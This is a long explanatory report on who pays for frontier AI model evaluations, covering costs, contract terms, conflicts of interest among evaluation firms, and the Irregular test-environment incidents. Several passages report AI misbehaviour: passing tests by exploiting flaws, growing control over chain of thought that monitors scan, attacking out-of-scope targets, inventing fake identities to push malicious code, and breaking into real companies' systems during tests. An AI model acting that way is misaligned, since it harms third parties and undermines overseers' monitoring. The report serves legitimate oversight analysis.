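# Who Pays for Frontier AI Model Evaluations, and How Payment Affects Independence and Coverage

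## What an evaluation costs and the forms in which it is paid for

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. A few developers train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An evaluation is a structured test, used to judge a model's risks, of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, its members mostly test whether a model can help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own.

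A few years ago, an evaluator typed a question and graded the model's answer. In many tests now, the evaluator places the model in a simulated computer environment, connects it to a "harness" (the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions), and gives it a task that takes many steps. Afterwards people have to read what the model did, because it may have passed by exploiting flaws in the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed passes that relied on such flaws.

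In-house evaluation, done by developers' own staff, is the main part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside evaluation as confirming and supplementing it. One reason to use outsiders, according to the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), is that they can check a safety claim by methods the developer did not use. A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that the developer chooses and pays to test its model. An independent evaluator takes no payment from that developer for the test, though it may still need the developer's permission to access the model. METR, for example, is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Public institutes are government bodies that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

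### The cost items

An evaluation needs people who can build test environments, get the best performance out of a model and read long transcripts. Developers want to hire the same people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies has risen so fast.

Tokens, the units of text by which developers bill model use, are another cost. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens (text the system has already processed and stored) and $30 per million output tokens. It lists MiniMax M2.7 at $0.30 per million for input and $1.20 for output. An agent rereads much of its own history at every step, so its token count rises quickly. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running the most expensive model once through a single software benchmark (a fixed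 set of tasks with a scoring rule) costs more than $2,200. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long AI research tasks, reports average costs per task ranging from $3.90 with LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Repeating each task multiplies these costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, with one attempt per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost analysis by the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost to roughly $320,000. The extra attempts are worthwhile because they show how consistently a model performs. On one benchmark the coalition cites, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs.

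The evaluator also has to decide how long the model may keep trying, and that choice affects the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. None of the models AISI tested could finish one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate of the longest cyber task the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Caps keep tests affordable, as AISI noted in work with the security firm Irregular, but a low cap can make a dangerous model look harmless. At GPT-5.5's list prices, 50 million tokens cost $25 if all are cached input and $1,500 if all are output, and real runs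 fall in between.

More spending does not always raise a model's score. On a health benchmark, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Extra spending helps mainly on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as code, mathematics and hacking, so testing costs grow fastest for some of the risks that worry evaluators most. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

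Some tests require computing power in addition to tokens, because the model under test has to train other models. The EvalEval Coalition puts the cost of one run of MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, at about $5,500, including $2,700 for rented graphics processors. Free tokens from a developer would not cover the processor rental, which is about half the total.

Tasks are expensive to write, and they become less useful once they or their answers appear in a model's training data, because a good score may then reflect memory. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly built tasks. Grading also takes labour. PaperBench, in which a model must replicate 20 research papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. A score means little without a human comparison, which takes more labour. For METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, human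 experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or as much as 568 hours of skilled labour.

Anyone who holds an unreleased model must also guard it. In February, METR (2026) described using an animal codename for each model, separate copies of the code for each evaluation, transcripts that only the assigned researchers can open, approved devices, automated monitoring, and security audits at least once a year. In March, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credits. METR increased its security spending after that theft and a later round of probing (METR, 2026). Mistakes are also a risk. OpenAI disclosed this year that a misconfigured environment at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, gave models access to the public internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate.

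The last item does not appear in the evaluator's accounts. A developer's engineers have to prepare early versions of the model, explain how to get its best performance, answer questions and check the draft report for confidential material. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating its experiments, and even that took several weeks of sharing data and collecting recommendations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

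### Cash, credits and access

Developers support outside testing with cash, credits and access. Cash is a fee for the work, and credits are prepaid or free model use or computing time. Access is permission to use what the public cannot, especially a model before its release. The developer alone decides whether to give pre-release access, unless a law compels it to. Credits, access and staff time are all in-kind support.

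OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free model use or both. Some decline it, and OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results. When an assessor accepts a fee, the arrangement is auditee-pays, meaning that the organisation being examined hires and pays its examiner. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them.

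Credits have a market price because developers sell the same tokens to other customers. An evaluator given a million dollars' worth of credits could, in principle, have raised the money and bought them instead. The gift probably costs the developer less than a million dollars, since the list price includes its margin. Access to an unreleased model has no market price because only its developer can provide it and developers don't sell it, so even a donor with unlimited funds couldn't buy it for an evaluator. The same is true of a version without safeguards and of the raw record of a model's reasoning, both of which OpenAI has given to some testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

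### A worked budget

Suppose an independent evaluator tests one model before its release. The token prices below are GPT-5.5's list prices, and every other number is invented. Assuming 90% of tokens are cached input, 5% are new input and 5% are output, the average price is $2.20 per million tokens.

| Line | Invented assumption | Cost | Who bears it if the developer gives free tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
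| Staff | 6 people, 8 weeks, $6,000 a week each | $288,000 | Donors or taxpayers |
| Tokens | 150 tasks, 8 attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt | $132,000 | Developer |
| Machines for the test environments | Rented by the hour | $18,000 | Donors or taxpayers |
| New tasks | 30 at $4,000 | $120,000 | Donors or taxpayers |
| Human experts for comparison | 480 hours at $150 | $72,000 | Donors or taxpayers |
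| Secure infrastructure | One test's share of the yearly cost | $60,000 | Donors or taxpayers |
| Pre-release access | None possible | No price | Developer |
| Total | | $690,000 | Developer $132,000, others $558,000 |

Free tokens cover about a fifth of this budget, but that share depends heavily on the token cap. If the evaluator allows 500 million tokens per attempt, the token cost rises to $1.32 million, the total to almost $1.9 million, and the developer's share to 70%. An evaluator without free tokens could instead run each task once for $16,500, but the result would be much less reliable. At MiniMax M2.7's list prices, the tokens in the original budget would cost less than $8,000, which few funded evaluators would need a developer to waive.

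### From the first outside tests to the present arrangement

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One of the groups was ARC Evals, which also partnered with Anthropic and later became METR. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, not audits, under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version. The companies provided compute credits as well as access from the start.

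Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. A network formed in 2024 now links institutes in nine countries and the European Union (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Resources are still scarce despite public money, and the French institute has written advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, access and expertise.

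Outside testing spread unevenly among developers over the same period. Google gave outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to a passage of its technical report quoted in a discussion of the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts that at a workshop that autumn Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies still wrote their own tests and graded themselves. By then OpenAI was combining internal tests with testing by paid and unpaid outsiders and both public institutes, according to its *Early access for safety testing*. In July 2025 a CAISI team worked with OpenAI to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent.

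METR's list of its model evaluations runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks almost all of them as partnerships with the developer. The three exceptions are evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that most outside assessments in the wider field still relied on public information and public products.

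Funding for today's arrangement is just as mixed. METR, for instance, has UK AISI as one of its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

| Payer | What it pays for | What it leaves to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | In-house teams; fees of contracted evaluators; free tokens, pre-release access and staff time for outsiders | Salaries, tasks and security at evaluators that refuse their money |
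| Taxpayers | Staff, tasks and infrastructure of public institutes; some grants and contracts for nonprofit evaluators | Pre-release access |
| Donors | Staff, tasks, human experts and security at nonprofit evaluators | Pre-release access and many of the tokens |
| Universities and research grants | Tokens at list price and rented computing, for tests of released models | Anything that requires an unreleased model |

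Who ought to pay is a separate matter, and it bears on coverage, the range of models, risks and stages of development that someone actually tests. Five views compete:

- Developers should pay for the testing of their own models, because they create the risks and earn the revenue.
- Governments should pay, through public institutes that answer to voters and have no product to sell.
- Evaluators should live on donations, so that no company they examine can cut off their income.
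- Developers should pay but should not choose the evaluator, for example through a pooled fund, which collects money from several developers and leaves the spending to a body that none of them controls.
- Governments should give outside researchers public computing resources, so that universities and small groups can run expensive tests without asking a developer for credits.

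## The view that developers should pay for testing their own models

The argument for this view resembles the one for the polluter-pays rule in environmental policy, which makes factories pay to control their emissions. Making developers pay also affects their incentives, because a riskier model that needs more testing then costs them more to bring to market. They would not face that extra cost if taxpayers or donors paid for the testing.

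Developers add that they are best placed to do the testing. The Frontier Model Forum says their staff have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and some tests depend on that knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes several such tests. In one, the model has to fix 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's own research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In another, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, to estimate how often Astra would overstep its instructions. An outsider would need OpenAI's code and its employees' records to build either test.

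Some evaluations also need more equipment than most organisations outside the big developers have. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss further for harmful purposes to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers still influenced this work. OpenAI changed the procedure after their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

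A developer can also test a model while training it. OpenAI found that Astra became better during training at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is worrying because OpenAI's monitoring systems scan that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI also ran alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its authorised limits, before it let staff use Astra widely as a coding agent. Outside evaluators usually get access later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

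The remaining argument is that each additional organisation with access adds some security risk. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the whole model, and a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Outside testers have also had accidents. Besides the misconfigured test environment at Irregular, one occurred during a UK AISI test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations.

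But developers have had accidents as well. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed stricter controls on its own training and testing. In-house testing limits how many people can leak a model, but it doesn't stop the model from getting out of the test environment.

### How the Frontier Model Forum describes outside testing

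The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments is the closest thing to a joint position, and it gives three purposes for outside testing.

Confirmation means that an assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test, reviewing its design, or examining the reasoning that led from the results to a decision to release the model. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, the assessor might repeat the tests for that threshold. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by other methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. The Forum would accept some of this work from a developer's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Supplementation means filling a gap in the developer's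 staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer to use internally.

Payment raises different problems for these two purposes. In supplementation, the developer buys a skill it needs, as in ordinary contracting. In confirmation, the developer pays an assessor to look for mistakes in the developer's own work, and the assessor may hope for another contract. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't propose different payment rules for the two.

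It gives more detail on choosing assessors. It says they should know the risk in question, use rigorous methods and be able to protect what they see, and that few organisations meet that standard. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessment goes. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements and receive only the information they need.

The Forum says little about payment in its report. It acknowledges that repeating a full set of tests imposes "real costs" in time and computing, and it lists "sustainable funding models" among the work still to do. It warns that outside assessment can't reach the necessary scale without a clear economic model. It doesn't suggest what a fair fee would be, who should set it, or how to protect an assessor who reports unfavorable findings from losing the next job.

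### What developers disclose about their terms

OpenAI says it offers to pay outside assessors because the field needs stable funding. In November 2025 it also released contract excerpts that show what assessors agree to.

One excerpt allows an assessor to use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review. OpenAI doesn't disclose how often it has asked for changes or refused permission.

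The broad definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own work product and anything produced by an unreleased model, including early snapshots. An assessor who tested a snapshot that never reached the public could therefore remain bound by confidentiality after the finished model came out. Another, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions.

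The definition also includes the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator that signed such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to reveal the fee. So when an evaluation report doesn't mention payment, the evaluator may not have been free to mention it.

Developers do not always name their outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) collects AI companies' answers to the nonprofit's questions about safety. In it, OpenAI names the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, while another answer mentions outside organisations without naming them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on external testing. METR, which takes no fees from developers, tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Google and Meta belong to the Forum, but its report describes practices that members use or are considering, so it does not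 commit any of them to a payment policy.

### In-house and outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The table sorts the main tests in OpenAI's system card by who ran them.

| Area | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Ten capability tests, two of which OpenAI is retiring | SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | Six benchmarks, plus supervised attacks on a real browser and operating system | Irregular |
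| AI self-improvement | Five tests | None reported |
| Alignment | Tests of obedience to restrictions, deception and workplace behaviour; simulated use inside OpenAI | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Whether monitors can catch misbehaviour | Tests with and without instructions to evade the monitor | UK AISI |
| Resistance to attacks on safeguards | Fixed, adaptive and automated attacks | Gray Swan, SecureBio, four unnamed firms |
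| Health, younger users and factual errors | Several benchmarks | None reported |

OpenAI did most of the testing, including all of it for AI self-improvement. The outside testers' work was often brief. UK AISI did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra during long tasks. OpenAI has given outside testers more time in the past. Its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure scheme for AI developers, mentions more than 100 outside testers who had several months with successive versions of GPT-4o.

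The division in the table is also not strict, because outsiders contributed to some of OpenAI's in-house tests. SecureBio wrote the 322 virology questions used in one, Gryphon Scientific helped build another, and companies and academics supplied unpublished laboratory data for several more.

In its account of Astra, OpenAI doesn't say which of these people and organisations it paid. It offers compensation to all outside testers, so some of them probably accepted it. OpenAI also doesn't name the four red-teaming firms, which are hired to try to defeat a model's safeguards, so a reader doesn't know whom to ask about payment. OpenAI reports that these firms found no jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met its criteria for severity. It presents its long relationships with them as a strength because they know its policies and systems well, but a sceptic would point out that such relationships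 also give the firms a steady income.

### The objection that developers grade their own homework

The usual objection to this view is that developers would be grading themselves, a complaint Rumman Chowdhury has made. A developer decides what to test and which scores count as dangerous, and it loses money if the results delay a release.

The Astra card shows how much judgement a developer can exercise when it tests its own model. OpenAI had the most to lose from a "Critical" rating, the highest in its risk framework, and it also chose the standard for that rating. It introduced three biology tests for the "Critical" level and admitted that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It chose provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three, by margins wide enough that a slightly stricter standard wouldn't have changed the result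 (0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on one test and 0.45 against 0.75 on another).

Comparing two of the alignment tests is more informative. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Astra never attacked it. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

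The tests differ in design, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI made its own test too easy. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI had warned that its result was limited evidence. But OpenAI's test alone would have given a more reassuring picture of the model.

Defenders of developer-run testing reply that companies can't publish whatever suits them, because a developer caught hiding a danger would lose customers and could face lawsuits or regulators. OpenAI has also published findings that were bad for business. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and added safeguards as a result. It reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. After the release, it corrected Astra's health scores because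 it had found a mistake in its test setup.

Outsiders can check published methods. Four of the six cyber benchmarks in the card are public. Researchers also scrutinise the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's reporting with that of OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so an outsider with the public version would be testing something different. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even invited assessors often struggle to get the exact prompts and scoring rules they need to repeat a test.

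This reply works better for false statements than for omissions. An outsider may eventually discover that a published score was wrong, but is unlikely to learn about a test that the developer never ran. Much of the objection is also about control, which depends only partly on money. If taxpayers paid OpenAI's testers, OpenAI would still design the tests and decide what to publish.

### The costs that developers leave out

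OpenAI says that part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra's tests used about 200,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing. That is equivalent to running 1,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a little over eight days. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, it would cost $300,000, more than twice the token bill in the worked budget above. The figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it.

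Neither the Astra card nor the Forum's report gives figures for the other large costs, which include in-house testers' salaries, contracted evaluators' fees, free tokens, and the staff time that developers spend supporting outsiders. Neither document gives a total for a model or compares it with what the developer spent on training. OpenAI also doesn't give the cost of having 19 scientists with doctorates take one of its biology tests for comparison and 12 take another. It asks more of outside evaluators, whose reports it wants to include token budgets and the cost of running the model.

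These gaps weaken the argument for making developers pay. That argument depends on a riskier model costing its developer more to test, and nobody outside the company can check this without the totals.

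## Commercial evaluation and red-teaming firms paid by developers

Developers don't publish what they pay contracted evaluators. The evaluators disclose a little more, mostly about their investors and what else they sell.

### What the firms sell and who owns them

Most of these organisations specialise in one kind of risk. Irregular tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models on dangerous biology, and Gray Swan tries to defeat their safeguards. Haize Labs sells automated red-teaming. Scale AI, best known for selling labelled training data to developers, also runs evaluations. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so any other developer that hires Scale is paying a firm partly owned by a competitor.

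Irregular is funded by venture capital. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023 as Pattern Labs, the name OpenAI used for it in the Future of Life Institute's survey. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million, which its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), describes as seed and Series A funding, usually the first two rounds in which a startup sells shares. Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the investment. A source quoted in Brandom's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (2025) said it valued the company at $450 million. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round, not yet completed, at more than three times that value. Thrive led a large funding round for OpenAI in 2024, so the deal would give a major OpenAI investor a stake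 in a firm that tests OpenAI's models.

The firm's income from customers is much smaller. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions "millions in annual revenue", and the company has about 50 employees. Investors who value it at $1.5 billion presumably expect it to sell much more than tests to a few developers.

Irregular's main product is a set of simulated networks, which are meant to let a model practise attacks without reaching real systems. Developers sometimes control part of the test. Anthropic, for instance, wrote the instructions that its models received in Irregular's environments. Irregular also sells defensive tools and advises developers on security plans, compliance and deployment policy, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The British government and Anthropic use its SOLVE framework for scoring cyber risks.

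Apollo Research began as a charity project and has since become a company. According to its 2023 launch post, it had eight staff, a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that handles a new project's money) and a funding gap of $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave it a start-up grant. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

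Apollo said it made the change because demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could easily serve, and because it expected AI safety to become a large market. The venture firm 50Y led its seed round. Philanthropy still pays for some of Apollo's governance work and research, but the investors' money is for a separate product team building Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents.

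| | Irregular | Apollo Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Venture-backed company | Public benefit corporation; a nonprofit project until 2026 |
| Known funding | $80 million raised by September 2025; a further round under negotiation a year later; customer fees | Seed round led by 50Y; fees for evaluations; some philanthropy |
| Developers whose models it has tested | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | OpenAI, among others |
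| Other products | Defensive tools, security advice, help with training | Monitoring tool for coding agents |
| Published rules on payment | OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on results covers its work for OpenAI | Own conflict-of-interest policy, published in November 2025 |

### How an engagement runs

The contract excerpts and policies that OpenAI has published give the clearest view of a paid test. Other developers may use different terms.

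The developer and the firm first agree on the scope. OpenAI commissions open-ended tests, in which the firm applies its own methods to a particular risk, and reviews of OpenAI's own methods. It also hires individual specialists to try a model on realistic problems. Before releasing GPT-5, it gave biology experts a version that would answer any request and asked them to score how much its advice would help a novice. Outside organisations tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. OpenAI decides which areas to have tested, so it can leave one out, as it apparently did with AI self-improvement for Astra.

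OpenAI's confidentiality agreement calls the evaluator a "Supplier" and bars it from using confidential information "commercially or otherwise, other than to perform Services for OpenAI". Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, so a firm that builds a test for OpenAI can't simply sell the same test to Google. Material the firm already had is exempt, which is probably how one firm can offer similar test environments to several developers. Ownership of new work varies by contract. In some, the evaluator keeps the right to use it for research, and in others OpenAI licenses that right back.

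By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a model that is ready for release or close to it. It grants deeper access when it thinks a test requires it. OpenAI says this can include early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, some internal test results, and the model's chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In some cases, OpenAI has also agreed not to retain the testers' data.

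In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It called for evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. The argument fits the facts of the incident, but Apollo would also gain a good deal of business if developers accepted it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the firm generally asks for a fee at fair market value. Like OpenAI, Apollo rules out payment that depends on the outcome. Neither company has published a price list, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular fee is ordinary or generous.

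OpenAI reviews the firm's draft findings. The clause that requires "review and approval in writing" does not limit the grounds for refusal, so it would give little support to a firm that disagreed with OpenAI about whether a sentence was accurate. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing them from influencing the conclusions.

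Finally, OpenAI summarises the work in the model's system card, and the firm may publish a longer report, as Irregular did for OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. Irregular found that the models sometimes ignored information they had just discovered and needed for the next step of an attack. It concluded that they "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". This conclusion favoured OpenAI, and the report gives technical reasons for it. But OpenAI writes the card and approves the firm's report, so readers who want an independent account have to wait for someone else to test the public version.

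### The case for paying firms

The best argument for commercial firms is that they can grow. In 2023 Apollo was asking donors for $1.4 million, and two years later Irregular announced that it had raised more than 50 times as much from investors. Much of that money will go into products, but it also pays for engineers and computers that the firm can use in its tests. A firm can also charge developers for each additional test, whereas a nonprofit whose workload doubles has to persuade donors to give more.

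Commercial firms can also compete for staff more easily than an evaluator funded by donations, such as METR. They can offer shares as well as salaries, and they can raise their fees when salaries rise. Apollo's conflict-of-interest policy states that evaluators across the field should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. If they aren't, the best people will probably work for the developers.

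Specialisation saves money because a firm can use the same work for several clients. In the worked budget above, new tasks and human experts cost $192,000. If four developers shared the tasks and the human comparison, each would pay $48,000. Clients also get a wider range of tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says external partners offer more diverse environments than Anthropic could build alone. Globes's *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) claims that Irregular's product also spares developers from needing hundreds of security staff for manual testing.

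Contracts also let developers set deadlines. A developer that needs results before it releases a model can make payment depend on timely delivery, whereas an unpaid evaluator can decide that another project matters more. This is an advantage if the alternative is no outside test at all, but a fast test may be careless. Lahav blamed human error and time pressures for his firm's accidents in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*.

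### Few customers and more than one product

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an evaluation firm had four developers as clients and each paid the same amount, losing one would cost it a quarter of its testing income. Few of its other potential customers could replace that contract, because most businesses use models that someone else trained. Even a firm with many clients for its other products might need the big developers for its reputation.

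New models also arrive every few months, so a firm's work on one test can affect whether it is hired for the next. OpenAI has cited Irregular's work on at least o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The ban on pay that depends on results protects the fee for the current test, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to hire the same firm again after an embarrassing report. A firm that wants the next contract might soften a conclusion without being asked, or choose a test that the model is likely to pass. Readers of the final report would find either hard to detect.

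To protect against this, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardising the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Two of Apollo's employees are among the paper's many contributors, though contributors don't necessarily endorse every proposal.

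Investors also value a firm's closeness to developers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* praises the firm for embedding itself in the leading AI companies, where it can see threats earlier than others. Sequoia is probably right that this makes the tests better, but it also makes Irregular more reluctant to damage its relationship with those companies.

Selling other products to the same customer makes the conflict worse. Nevo told Globes that Irregular is improving models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". If the firm later tests a model it helped to train, a bad result reflects on its own work. Also, when a developer trains a model on exercises that resemble the firm's tests, a better score may reflect only familiarity with that kind of test. Irregular could avoid both problems by keeping its training staff and exercises separate from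 its testing, but an outsider would need to see the arrangements to know whether it does.

Apollo faces a similar problem with Watcher. It plans to sell the tool first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those companies build the models that Apollo evaluates. Its conflict-of-interest policy prohibits miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Those rules are stricter than anything OpenAI has published about its evaluators. But Apollo wrote them two months before announcing its new status, and they don't cover selling products to a company under evaluation. A developer that bought Watcher for thousands of engineers could easily end up paying Apollo more for the tool than for evaluations.

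Apollo's main safeguard is its structure, which separates the product team from research and reserves one of three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI employee. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. The mission director has a duty to object when commercial interests threaten the mission, but normally can't outvote the other two directors.

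The same ties also have benefits. A firm that finds a weakness and helps fix it does more for safety than one that only writes a report. Income from other products may also make an evaluator more independent, if it comes mostly from customers whose models the firm doesn't test. Sales of Watcher to banks, for instance, would make Apollo less dependent on OpenAI. The share of a firm's income that comes from developers whose models it tests therefore matters more than whether it sells products, and neither Irregular nor Apollo has published that share.

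### Who answered for the Irregular incidents

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' computer systems during tests that used Irregular's environments. The models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic disclosed its case first, on 30 July, and named Irregular as the partner. OpenAI and Meta followed in August. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google confirmed its own case in September.

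The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and Google's happened in May. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the open connection until late July, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident, and it also informed Meta and Google. Anthropic was able to discover Irregular's mistake because it held the test records. Sharing one supplier had saved the developers money but exposed them all to its errors.

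The companies described the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies, admitted that both could have checked the connection and read the logs more carefully, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". According to Globes, Irregular attributed the breach both to its own incorrect internet settings and to how its customers had set up their software. Lahav later said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". He has released few technical details, and an 11,000-word post he published in August didn't explain what had gone wrong.

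Each client decided for itself when to tell the public. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other customers, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). By then Irregular had told Google, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because its model had stopped on its own. It confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google made sure the three affected companies knew. Irregular may have had a contractual duty to keep quiet, as OpenAI's suppliers would. By contrast, UK AISI published its own account of the accident in its testing.

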